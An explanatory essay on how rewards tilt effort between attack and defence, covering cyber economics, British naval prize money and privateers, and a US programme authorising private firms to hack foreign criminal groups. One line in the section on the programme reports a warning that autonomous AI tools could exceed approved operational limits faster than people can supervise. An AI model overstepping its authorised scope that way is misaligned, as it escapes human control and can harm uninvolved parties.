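# Offence versus Defence Incentives in Cyber Operations and Among AI Developers

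## How rewards divide effort between attack and defence

Some organisations can both attack others and protect themselves. A navy can hunt enemy merchant ships or escort its own country's. A military cyber command can break into foreign computer networks or help to secure domestic ones. Companies face a similar choice, since staff who know how to break into software usually also know how to secure it. People, money and time are limited, so these organisations have to divide them between attack and defence, and the division depends a good deal on how each is rewarded. Rewards for successful attacks and for finishing ahead of a rival are old and common, and both can draw effort away from protection even where protection would do more good.

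### Terms

Offence means effort to enter, take from or damage another party's systems. Defence means effort to prevent or limit harm to one's own systems or to systems that many parties share. One agency may do both. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists national governments among the defenders because they share information, set standards, monitor networks and can penetrate rivals' networks to disrupt an impending attack. Such a break-in is offence by the definition above, even though its purpose is protective.

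In computing, an attack often starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes it. One well-known exploit is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for Microsoft Windows. According to *Cybersecurity For Defense Economists* (2022), it gave the NSA access to information on any machine running Windows 8 or older. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the code and released it. At the end of June 2017, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many machines still lacked it.

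NotPetya also illustrates an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. It entered through Ukrainian tax software and spread through local subsidiaries into multinational companies. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed companies that it hit directly, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. They conservatively estimated that these companies' customers, who did not run the companies' computers, lost $7.3 billion, four times what the companies themselves lost. The same thing happened on a smaller scale within networks. NotPetya took passwords from unpatched machines and used them to reach patched ones, so one administrator's failure to patch could expose machines that others had patched.

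An equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice, can be bad for everyone in it. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, point to more secure versions of the Internet's core protocols. Such a protection technology may cost each adopter more than it returns until enough others have adopted it. If every network waits for others to go first, none adopts it, and none can improve its position by adopting it alone.

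### Whether attack is easy, and whether it pays

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. The term comes from military studies and draws on several theories. Lohn found writers using it to describe the likelihood of war, spending, damage and the power to coerce, and concluded that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

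The incentive to attack or defend depends on what the person who decides gets out of an hour of attack compared with an hour of defence, and it can differ sharply from the offence-defence balance. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, is an example. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, published in International Security, summarises Rebecca Slayton's cost-benefit analysis, which estimates that the attackers' costs were probably far higher than Iran's, mainly because they needed detailed intelligence on how the centrifuges ran. The attack delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The defender did better on cost alone, but both sides valued the programme so highly that the perceived benefits of attacking and defending greatly exceeded the expense.

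In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton concludes that any measure of the balance must include the value of an operation as well as its cost. There is a case for measuring the two separately, because that shows where they don't match. An attack can be expensive, achieve little and still look worth ordering. Conversely, a security firm whose testers break into clients' systems every week could easily attack a stranger, but it would earn nothing lawful by doing so, since, as Lohn notes, states are the only attackers that can claim legitimacy.

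The incentive to invest also affects how useful any finding about the balance between attack and defence is. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a theoretical result in which high investment on both sides ends up favouring the defender helps only if companies actually invest. An attacker who invests has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing under almost any technology.

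### Three ways of paying

An attack-contingent reward is one that the actor receives only if an attack succeeds. The simplest form is a share of what a raider seizes. A raider paid this way earns nothing for a failed raid or for time spent defending the home port.

A rank prize goes to whoever finishes first or scores highest, whatever the margin. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* showed that, for workers who do not mind risk, pay by rank can allocate resources as efficiently as pay by output. But rank also depends on rivals' results, so contestants can rise by sabotaging each other where sabotage is possible. If the prize is for speed, contestants who take time for careful protective work lose places. Software markets have long worked in a somewhat similar way. Anderson and Moore describe "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational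 behaviour for a vendor, because customers reward new features and early arrival. Microsoft invested heavily in the security of Windows only after it dominated the market.

Defenders are paid for preventing losses or repairing flaws. A fee for each repaired flaw is simple to administer, but it pays the same for a trivial bug as for a disastrous one unless someone grades them by severity. Paying for prevented losses is closer to what the payer wants but much harder to do.

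### Why attack is easier to reward

A successful attack leaves something to count, such as a captured ship, a stolen file or a disabled server, whereas a successful defence leaves no visible change. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, notes that nobody can observe an organisation's level of security directly, but a breach immediately confirms that it was poor. The usual formula for the return on security spending divides the reduction in expected losses by the money spent. To use it, a firm needs the probability and size of a loss before and after the investment, but firms that have been attacked tend to keep quiet about it.

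Studies that compare security spending with attacks often find that heavier spenders suffer more attacks, probably because valuable targets attract attackers and also buy more protection. A manager who looked only at this correlation might cut the security budget. But Moore cites one study that controlled for industry and the timing of investments, and it found that firms with more countermeasures had fewer incidents.

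Elections offer a comparison from outside computing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but showed no response, on average, to spending on preparedness. Yet a dollar of preparedness saved more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. One of several explanations Healy and Malhotra offer is that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. Disaster relief is not a form of attack, so the comparison applies only to visibility, where it is close.

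The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes that voters are so short-sighted. It draws on later research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, and argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation. If that is right, officials misjudge what voters will reward, and budgets will still lean towards relief until officials change their minds. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) describes a similar problem for managers inside firms.

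Even when a loss can be measured perfectly, it may fall on someone other than the organisation that could have prevented it. When the credit bureau Equifax lost the records of 143 million people in 2017, much of the harm fell on those people, other financial institutions and the US government. Equifax therefore had less reason to prevent the breach than the total damage would suggest. The benefits of defence also go partly to others. A researcher who reports a flaw protects every user of the program but receives at most a bounty and some reputation, so Moore expects less searching for flaws than would be best for society.

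Anderson and Moore trace many security failures to this gap between the party that guards a system and the party that suffers when it fails. Their best-known case is card fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks suffered more fraud and, according to Anderson and Moore, also spent more on security, because staff who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously grew careless. Moore also reports the higher fraud in a later account, but he stresses the British banks' weaker incentive to invest, which is slightly at odds with their higher spending.

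### A worked example

Suppose an actor has 10 units of effort to divide between attack, *a*, and defence, *d*. Attack brings in 12√a and defence avoids losses worth 16√d. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, as happens when an actor attacks the easiest targets first.

Suppose the actor gives full weight to both results. One more unit of attack adds about 6/√a, and one more unit of defence adds about 8/√d. The best division makes these equal, since otherwise shifting a little effort from one to the other would raise the total. That requires d/a = 16/9, which gives a = 3.6 and d = 6.4.

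Now suppose the actor keeps half of what attack brings in, but would have borne only one eighth of the losses that its defence prevents, with other people bearing the rest. Its own return is then 6√a + 2√d. An extra unit is worth 3/√a in attack and 1/√d in defence, which are equal when a is nine times d, so the actor chooses a = 9 and d = 1. Its own return rises from about 16.4 to 20, while the combined value falls by about 11.

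| Division of effort | Attack gains | Losses avoided | Total | Total if attack gains only change hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3.6, d = 6.4 (both weighed fully) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 63.2 | 40.5 |
| a = 9, d = 1 (keeps a half and an eighth) | 36 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| a = 0, d = 10 (defence only) | 0 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

The fall from 63 to 52 looks moderate because both totals count everything that attack brings in as new value. If the actor takes those gains from someone else, the victim's loss cancels them and only the avoided losses remain, so the total falls from 40.5 to 16. Any destruction along the way would make the result worse. A government at war may reasonably count an enemy's loss as a gain, so which column to use depends on whose welfare matters.

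The division here depends on the ratio between the two shares. An actor that kept half of both results, or an eighth of both, would go back to 3.6 and 6.4. A payer can therefore correct the tilt by raising the reward for defence or cutting the reward for attack. The size of the tilt depends on the square roots, and other curves would make it larger or smaller.

### What attack and defence have to share

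The example assumes a fixed pool of 10 units, and the effect of abolishing the attack reward depends on that assumption. If the actor could instead hire separate attack and defence teams of any size, at a price of 1 per unit, the same kept shares would lead it to hire attackers until 3/√a equals 1 and defenders until 1/√d equals 1. This again gives a = 9 and d = 1. If the attack reward is then abolished, all 10 units move into defence under the fixed pool. Under separate hiring, the attack team disappears but defence stays at 1, because only the low reward for defence was limiting its size.

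So attack pay crowds out defence only where both draw on something shared, such as a budget, a group of skilled staff or a single secret flaw. The general theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, who studied employers that want several things from one worker and can measure only some of them. Their running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects curiosity and writing, which the tests miss. For two tasks of which the employer can measure only one, the best bonus on the measured task rises and falls with

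B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. In the extreme case, where the worker's cost depends only on total hours and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus. The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. If the tasks are independent, C₁₂ is zero, so the second term drops out and the employer can set the bonus without considering the unmeasured task.

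C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. This may be the case in computer security. In the International Security brief, Slayton stresses that attackers and defenders need very similar skills, and that one of the best ways to protect a system is to attack it oneself under controlled conditions. Practice at offence might therefore improve defence. Slayton draws the opposite policy lesson, that a state can stay ready to attack by concentrating on defence, but the overlap in skills supports either conclusion. Skilled labour was the main cost for both sides in Stuxnet, however, and an engineer who spends this month on a foreign network can't spend it on a domestic one. Attack and defence therefore compete for engineers' time in the short term, though they may well help each other over an engineer's career.

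Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong bonuses only in the first. For a government, that would mean separate attack and defence organisations, each with its own staff. Their budgets must also be separate, or the side with countable successes can win the argument over money every year. Separation doesn't resolve the conflict over a secret vulnerability, because the same flaw can't be both kept for attack and repaired, even if two agencies share the work.

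## Naval prize money and privateers

Prize money was a share in the value of captured enemy ships and their cargoes. It made some British naval officers very rich between the late seventeenth century and 1815, and Parliament ended the practice for good in 1948. It is a useful test of rewards that depend on attacking, because the small warships that hunted enemy merchant ships also had to escort British ones, and a captain could rarely do both at once.

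### From capture to payment

Under English law, an enemy ship captured at sea belonged to the Crown, which gave part or all of its value to the captors. According to The National Archives' *War at sea privateers and prize papers*, the purpose was to make crews enthusiastic about the war on enemy commerce. The captors could be navy crews or privateers, which were warships that private investors owned and equipped under a government licence.

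Neither naval crews nor privateers could lawfully sell a captured ship until a prize court had condemned it by ruling the capture lawful. Morley (2000), in *British-Colonial Privateering in the War of the Spanish Succession 1702-1713*, describes the procedure in Britain's American and Caribbean colonies from 1708. The captor brought the ship into port with its cargo unopened, along with two or three of the captured crew. The court asked these witnesses up to 34 questions about the ship's nationality, owners, destination and capture, and compared their answers with the ship's papers. The judge had five days to finish this examination. Public notices then invited claims from anyone with an interest in the ship or cargo. Claimants had 20 days from the start of the case to file, and had to offer security for double the court costs. If nobody came forward, the judge had ten days to rule. If the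 seizure proved unlawful, the owner got the ship back and the captor was liable for losses and costs.

Payment was much slower than these deadlines suggest. During the War of 1812 it could take three years or more after capture, and many seamen sold their claims at a large discount.

For most of the Napoleonic Wars, the navy divided the proceeds of a capture into eighths. The captain took two, and the admiral who had signed the ship's orders took one. The lieutenants and officers of equal rank shared one, the warrant officers shared one, and the petty officers shared one. The rest of the crew shared the remaining two. Any naval ship within sight of the capture could also claim a share.

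The richest single prize was the Hermione, a Spanish ship carrying bullion, cocoa and tin home from Lima. The frigate Active and the sloop Favourite met her off Cadiz on 31 May 1762. Her crew did not know that war had broken out and surrendered without resistance. Royal Museums Greenwich's *To Captain Sawyer, and Captain Pownall this view of the Hermione* values the cargo at about £510,000 and each seaman's share at 30 years' pay. History in Portsmouth's *Events in Portsmouth* reprints a contemporary list of what the Active's crew and their superiors received.

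| Recipients | Number | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral and commodore | 2 | £64,963 between them |
| Captain of the Active | 1 | about £65,000 |
| Commissioned officers | 3 | £13,005 |
| Warrant officers | 8 | £4,336 |
| Petty officers | 20 | £1,807 |
| Seamen and marines | 150 | £485 |

That August a British expedition captured Havana and ten Spanish ships of the line, the largest class of warship. This was a far more important victory than the capture of the Hermione, yet each of the 42 naval captains present received £1,600, about a fortieth of what each captain made from the Hermione. A captain's reward depended on the value of the cargo and the number of people sharing it, not on the danger or the effect on the war.

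### Licences and bonds

A letter of marque was the licence that distinguished a privateer from a pirate, who risked execution for the same acts. Such licences began as a way to recover a particular loss. In 1293 a Portuguese cruiser seized a cargo of fruit bound for Bayonne. When Portugal would not return it or pay, the English Crown allowed the owner of the ship that had carried it to seize Portuguese property for five years, or until he had made good the loss. By the eighteenth century, letters of marque no longer limited holders to recovering a loss, and let them take any enemy merchant ship while the commission lasted. Some people now want to revive these licences for private hackers.

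In return the owners posted a bond of £1,500 for a crew of fewer than 150 and £3,000 for a larger one, and could lose it if the crew broke the rules. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, told privateer captains to help British ships under attack, keep a journal, report enemy movements and bring prisoners safely into port. Abandoning prisoners on a remote coast carried the death penalty. Colonial governors could also limit a commission to a few months, so the privateer had to come back to ask for another.

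Investors and crews bore most of the risk. During the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), privateersmen sailing from British ports usually received no wages and paid for their own food out of their prize money. The owners generally took half of each prize and another 10% for fees, the captain took 8%, and everyone else shared the remaining 32%. Some merchant ships carried a letter of marque as a sideline to a trading voyage and paid their crews monthly wages. Morley found that these ships outnumbered specialised privateers in northern waters, where there was less enemy trade to catch.

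### Allen's explanation of the navy's rules

*The British Navy Rules* (2002), an influential account of the naval system by the economist Douglas Allen, starts from the difficulty of supervising a captain who might be out of contact for months. Sailing ships depended on the wind, so a captain who had avoided a battle could nearly always blame the weather, and the Admiralty could not easily tell bad luck from laziness or fear. For a captain on a fixed wage, avoiding the enemy was the comfortable choice. Prize money gave him a reason to seek out enemy ships and, since he then expected to fight, to drill his crew to fight well.

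But prizes also drew captains towards the wrong targets. A lightly armed merchantman full of silver was worth more to a captain than a warship that could shoot back. From 1708 the Crown paid "head money" of £5 for each crew member of an enemy warship taken or sunk. A ship with 300 men brought £1,500, of which the captain usually got a quarter, or £375. The captors could also sell the ship if they hadn't sunk it. Captains earned only their wages for blockading ports, scouting and carrying messages. History Today's *Paths of Glory* describes ambitious officers choosing frigates over the boredom of blockade duty, and one of them, Henry Digby, took more than 50 vessels in two years.

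Allen argues that the navy's other rules held this pull in check. The Articles of War, the navy's criminal code, made it an offence to hang back from a fight, and in 1757 a firing squad shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost against a French fleet. The Fighting Instructions required fleets to form a single line and seek the upwind side of the enemy. The line made each captain's conduct visible to the admiral and the neighbouring ships, and being upwind made it harder to slip away because the wind carried a ship towards the enemy. Lieutenants kept their own logs and hoped for commands of their own, so they had little reason to cover up for a captain who avoided action. The navy also kept more captains than it had ships, and a captain who lost a command went on half-pay and lost any chance of prizes.

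*Captains and Colonies* (Miles, 2014) provides independent evidence on that last point. Tyrwitt Cayley, an unemployed captain, petitioned the Admiralty for years in the 1720s for any post, even escorting convoys or guarding a colony. Convoy duty was therefore worth having when the alternative was half-pay, though Cayley was writing in peacetime, when a captain escorting convoys missed few chances to take prizes.

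The comparison with other forces supports Allen's reading. Privateers did without most of these rules because their owners and crews both wanted cargoes, and nobody needed them to fight warships. The army sold officers' commissions, which the navy never did. Allen explains the difference by how closely an officer's private gain matched what the Crown wanted. The highest bidder for command of a frigate would probably have been the captain who expected to make the most from capturing merchant ships, whereas the Admiralty needed captains who would also fight warships.

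Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, objects that Allen infers that the rules were efficient from the fact that they existed. Rules can also survive because powerful people profit from them. Admirals decided whether a frigate cruised for prizes or escorted convoys, and they collected an eighth of every prize taken under their orders, so they had a financial interest in cruising. The rules Allen describes seem better suited to making captains fight than to making them stay with a convoy.

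### Did captains neglect convoys?

Miles describes naval captains who left merchant ships without proper cover so that they could trade on their own account or collect fares from passengers. Others demanded "convoy money" for safe passage through dangerous waters, which amounted to a protection racket. In 1697–98, reports of such abuses led Parliament to pass an act against fraud in the navy.

These are individual cases, most of them do not involve prizes, and there is no figure for how often escorts went missing. Low pay may explain more of them than prize money does. In 1700 the captain of a fourth-rate, a middle-sized warship often sent on convoy, earned £14 per 28-day month, or about £182 a year. One contemporary put the expenses of a London family of six at £232 before rent. A captain therefore had reason to seek extra income, and prizes were only one source of it.

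Merchants' complaints suggest something similar. The record of the House of Lords for December 1707, on British History Online, lists weak convoys, sailings at the wrong season and a "great Want of Cruizers" in and near the Channel. The first example was a fleet bound for the West Indies that enemy ships attacked in 1706 while the warship Gosport was escorting it. These were mostly failures by the people who assigned the ships. The worst convoy loss of the following decades was not caused by greed either. In August 1780 a French and Spanish fleet with 32 ships of the line captured 55 of 63 British merchantmen. The escort of one ship of the line and two frigates fled, but it could hardly have won.

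*Convoys*, published in The Naval Review, reviews a history of the wars of 1793–1815 and judges convoying a success overall. Prize money was at its height in those years, so generous rewards for attack were at least compatible with effective protection.

Prize money could influence what captains did within their orders, but it did not settle how the navy as a whole divided its strength. *The Role of the Royal Navy in the Support and Advancement of British Slavery* (Pooley, 2019) examines the Admiralty's instructions to captains who escorted ships, many of them slavers, to West Africa in the 1790s and 1800s. In these instructions, "annoyance of the enemy" was commonly a secondary task, to begin once the convoy had arrived. The Admiralty also decided how many ships went to each station. In 1804 it had 27,001 men in the Channel Fleet, whose main job was to prevent an invasion, and 13,839 on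 the two Caribbean stations.

### The Act of 1708

Parliament answered the merchants within months. *The Cruisers and Convoys Act, 1708* (2011) reproduces the opening of the law, which required at least 43 warships to cruise at suitable stations to protect merchant shipping. These ships were in addition to the main battle fleet and the escorts for distant convoys, and twelve of them had to guard the coasts of northern Britain.

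The same act also raised the reward for attack. Naval crews had kept half the net value of a prize under a proclamation of 1702, and now kept all of it. Privateers no longer had to surrender a tenth of what they took. Morley attributes the change partly to the hope that more private investment in raiding would free the navy to protect trade, which is close to the division of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But doubling the navy's share worked against this division, because the captains who were supposed to protect trade now gained twice as much from a capture.

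The quota and the higher reward could still serve the same purpose when the prizes were enemy raiders. A cruiser that took a French privateer in the Channel earned money and made merchant ships safer. Elsewhere the quota guaranteed only that a ship was assigned to a station, and did little to stop its captain from sailing off after a rich cargo. Lawmakers kept the generous shares in later prize acts but left no clear measure of what the quota had achieved.

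### What the raiding achieved

Supporters of prize money can cite Britain's record in single-ship actions during the Seven Years' War, when its opponents suffered about seven casualties for every British one. If prize money led captains to seek battle and prepare for it, it explains part of this record. But Britain also had a large fleet and ports around the world, and the effect of prize money is hard to separate from these advantages. France is an imperfect comparison because the two navies differed in their orders as well as in what their officers could expect to earn. French naval officers could also claim prize money, but they seldom earned any because French doctrine required fleets to avoid actions that might endanger their mission.

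Privateers cost the Treasury little, and Morley credits those from the British colonies with hundreds of captures worth hundreds of thousands of pounds in the war of 1702–1713. They often took more prizes than the navy did. Morley argues that they also protected British trade indirectly. In 1708, for example, Boston privateers recaptured five ships that a French squadron had taken from Nevis. But a count of captures only roughly measures the damage to enemy trade, because it leaves out voyages that merchants cancelled and includes ships that the enemy retook before they reached port. The enemy often retook ships because a privateer had to split its crew to sail each prize home.

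Raiding could also increase the number of raiders on the other side. After British warships destroyed much of St Malo's fishing fleet, the port's shipowners turned to privateering. Morley found the same response in the Caribbean and along the southern coast of North America, where merchants who could no longer trade safely put their ships and money into privateering. A state that pays for attacks on trade may therefore increase the number of enemy privateers, an effect that prize court accounts don't record.

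Privateers and navies both needed trained sailors, and sharing a resource of this kind makes attack crowd out defence. French privateering drew experienced men away from a navy that was already short of them. British officials sometimes used licensing to prevent this. In 1706 they refused a commission to one privateer, the Charles, because seamen were extremely scarce and a large fleet was preparing for the West Indies. Jamaica let its privateers sail but required their crews to return every six months for military service.

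### Why the safeguards mattered

The rules on captures relied on officers to enforce them, and they failed when a commander broke them himself. In September 1665 the Earl of Sandwich's fleet captured 13 Dutch East India Company ships. Sandwich feared that the king would be less generous than usual, so he and his senior officers took thousands of pounds' worth of goods before any court had ruled on the capture. Sailors then joined in and stole or ruined much of the remaining spice cargo. Sandwich lost his command, and the government lost money that could have sent the fleet back to sea.

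Some people with power over prize courts profited from captures. In the 1590s the Lord High Admiral invested in privateers, collected a share of prizes, and readily pressed the judge who ruled on them. Later, colonial judges received no salary and lived on fees. Some courts based those fees on the value of the prize, and West Indian courts gained a reputation for overvaluing ships. In 1705 Judge Nathaniel Byfield refused to condemn a Spanish ship because the privateer's commission was invalid. Two colonial governors and the local commissioner of prizes, who owned part of the privateer, pressed him to change the ruling. Byfield came to believe that his life was in danger and reversed it. Prize courts like this made captures look lawful but did little to restrain them.

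Liability worked better at giving investors a reason to police behaviour that the Admiralty could not see, at least when they expected an honest judgment. A £3,000 bond was small beside the richest prizes, and the navy had too few ships in the colonies to catch many offenders. But owners could also lose the prize itself and face heavy legal costs, so they made crews sign agreements not to plunder ships before condemnation, distort evidence, mistreat prisoners or seize neutral vessels.

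The law rewarded protection least. From 1643 the owner of a recaptured English ship could get it back by paying one eighth of its value to the ship that had retaken it. The reward came from the person who benefited, and the rescue was easy to prove. In 1801 the US Supreme Court applied the same principle to a neutral merchant ship that an American warship had retaken from the French. But a naval crew kept half the value of an enemy prize in 1702, and all of it from 1708. An enemy ship was then worth eight times as much to its captors as a rescued British ship of equal value. An escort that kept the enemy away earned nothing extra. At those rates, an escort could gain by losing a merchant ship and then retaking it, although this is an inference from the law and not a documented practice.

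Under the *Navy Act 1779*, an armed merchantman with a letter of marque had no share in any prize taken while it sailed in a convoy under naval protection, even one it took itself. This removed a reason to leave the convoy to chase prizes, without paying anyone more for staying.

Another difficulty with paying for protection is that the payment may reward rescue but not prevention, as happened in the navy's campaign against the slave trade. From 1808 the government paid crews £60 for each man they freed from a slave ship, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. It cut the rate to £10 a person in 1825 and to £5 in 1830. A captain earned no bounty for stopping a slaver before it had taken anyone on board, although that would have spared people the most. Captures declined, and in 1839 the government added a payment of £1 10s for each ton of the captured ship, so that crews would also be paid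 for stopping an empty slaver.

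## Paying private companies to hack criminals

In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert of Arizona proposed a bill to revive letters of marque for use against online fraud. Congress has not acted on the bill, but a year later President Trump ordered the government to set up a programme in which vetted American companies may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups. The order does not specify how the companies will earn money. How they earn it will affect which criminals they pursue and how willing they are to stop when an operation goes wrong.

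### From the bill to the memorandum

Schweikert's bill, H.R. 4988, is named the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, after the compounds where workers, some of them coerced, defraud people online. It would let the president commission private people and companies to seize persons and property abroad. They could target anyone the president judges to belong to a criminal enterprise that is involved in cybercrime and responsible for an act of aggression against the United States. The bill's definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments. Those commissioned would have to post a bond in an amount the president chooses.

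The bill sets up no prize court and does not specify who keeps the property. In his office's press release, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Rep. David Schweikert, spoke of recovering stolen assets and of restitution. That suggests victims would get money back, but the hackers would also need to be paid somehow.

The administration was keener on using companies than on the licences. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), a Bloomberg report it carried in December, describes a draft strategy that would enlist private firms in attacks on criminal and state-sponsored hackers. In the final version, published in March 2026, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", as quoted in Washington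 Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026).

Officials played this down within weeks. Thomas Lind of the Office of the National Cyber Director told a conference in Prague that the strategy did not mean letters of marque or "hack back", in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's systems. The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber 'letters of marque' speculation* also quotes the office's director, Sean Cairncross, who ruled out companies running offensive campaigns. Contractors seem to have expected otherwise, as Defense One (2026) reported that firms were already bidding for offensive work by April. Trump signed the memorandum on 12 August.

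### How an operation would run

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, the full text of that memorandum, puts the programme in the National Coordination Center, a federal unit for fighting cross-border crime. Two directors oversee the programme, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must first pass vetting of its skills, record, premises and staff, and sign a contract with one of the two departments.

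The company can then propose operations. The directors must review each proposal, consult each other and approve it in writing before the company acts. The operating procedures must also include a check with the State Department, the military, the intelligence agencies and others, so that the company doesn't accidentally interfere with their operations. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve such an operation.

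Companies may run two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, they collect information from a system they have entered without its owner's permission, and try to stay unnoticed. In an effects operation, they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or the data on them.

The target must be a foreign group that commits computer-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. It cannot be an institutional part of a foreign government or work wholly under a government's direction. Officials are to assume that neither exclusion applies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that does occasional jobs for an intelligence service therefore remains eligible. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the exclusions more broadly than the memo does, treating all state-associated groups as forbidden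 targets.

The procedures must also let the two departments demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The departments can choose not to require the bond, though many accounts of the programme describe it as mandatory.

If a company finds that its operation has gone beyond what the directors approved, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit the harm to the people affected and tell the Center at once. It must also report any imminent attack on critical infrastructure that it discovers, and any sign that its own operation may cause deaths or amount to an armed attack. These duties depend on the company noticing the problem and admitting it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that AI tools acting on their own could exceed the approved limits faster than people can supervise them, which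 could cost the company its bond.

Participating companies may also sign commercial agreements with private businesses, which can share what they know about the groups attacking them so that the company can propose a response. They may sign similar agreements with federal, state and local agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a fact sheet issued with the memorandum, encourages such deals. A bank that has lost money to a gang could share its security team's findings, and nothing in the memorandum stops it from also paying the company. A company with such clients has a reason to pursue groups that rob banks before those that rob pensioners. Participating companies must disclose these contracts to the Center, so officials can at least see whom a proposal would benefit.

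All this depends on an exemption in the main American law against hacking for authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers private companies working for those agencies. The memorandum also does not protect companies from state or foreign hacking laws, or from lawsuits by people they harm.

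### The missing payment rule

Critics immediately called the programme privateering. In an essay for Aspen Digital, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, treats the bond as proof because it regulates how a company uses force, as privateers' bonds did. Ordinary contractors' bonds, by contrast, guarantee that the government gets what it paid for. Lynch says the administration's best defence is that the companies are supervised contractors who need approval for every operation and take no prizes.

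The memorandum doesn't settle that last point, because it neither grants nor forbids prizes. Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* reported in August that the government would pay the companies. Payment is likely, because the programme requires contracts and federal law generally bars agencies from accepting unpaid services, but the amount and the basis are still open. Cooper and Chertoff expect the terms to appear when the departments invite bids.

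The operating procedures were due on 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the program and had not decided how to pay or protect participating firms. Neither the procedures nor a payment rule appears to have become public by early December.

Luke Alsip, a US Navy Reserve officer who runs a group promoting modern privateering, has made the best-developed proposal for a payment rule. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering*, Alsip suggests giving hackers what amounts to prize money, either a share of the money they recover or a payment based on the value of the assets they disrupt and seize. Alsip argues that even a small share could support a billion-dollar industry.

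Letting hackers keep a share of the money they recover would also leave less for victims. In March, in *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026), Trump told the attorney general to recommend within 90 days a way to compensate fraud victims from funds seized from the gangs. Alsip could answer that victims are better off receiving nine tenths of money that would otherwise not be recovered. That holds only where the government could not have seized the money itself, and Alsip notes that the government has already recovered Bitcoin tied to a ransomware group.

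### Four ways of paying

Suppose a company has enough staff for one of three jobs next quarter. It could take $20 million in cryptocurrency from the wallet of a nearly retired gang, which would prevent only $1 million of further fraud. It could wreck the servers of an active gang that spends money as fast as it steals it, which would prevent $30 million of fraud but leave nothing to seize. Or it could take down 15 fake shopping sites, each under a separate approval, which would prevent only $2 million of fraud because the owners would soon rebuild them.

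The table shows what the company would earn under four invented rates: $1 million a quarter whatever it does, $150,000 for each approved operation, 10% of what it seizes, or 5% of the losses it prevents.

| Job | Fixed fee | Fee per approved operation | Share of seized funds | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the wallet | $1 million | $150,000 | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Wreck the servers | $1 million | $150,000 | nothing | $1.5 million |
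| Take down 15 sites | $1 million | $2.25 million | nothing | $100,000 |

A company on a fixed fee has no financial reason to prefer any of the three and will probably choose the easiest. Like a naval captain on a plain wage, it may neglect the targets that are hardest to reach. But it has no reason to exaggerate a target, and it loses nothing by stopping when an operation goes wrong, which is a large advantage in a programme that depends on companies to report their own mistakes. The memorandum calls for a review of each company at least once a year, which gives an idle company some reason to worry. If the reviewers count operations, though, the fixed fee will gradually turn into a fee per operation.

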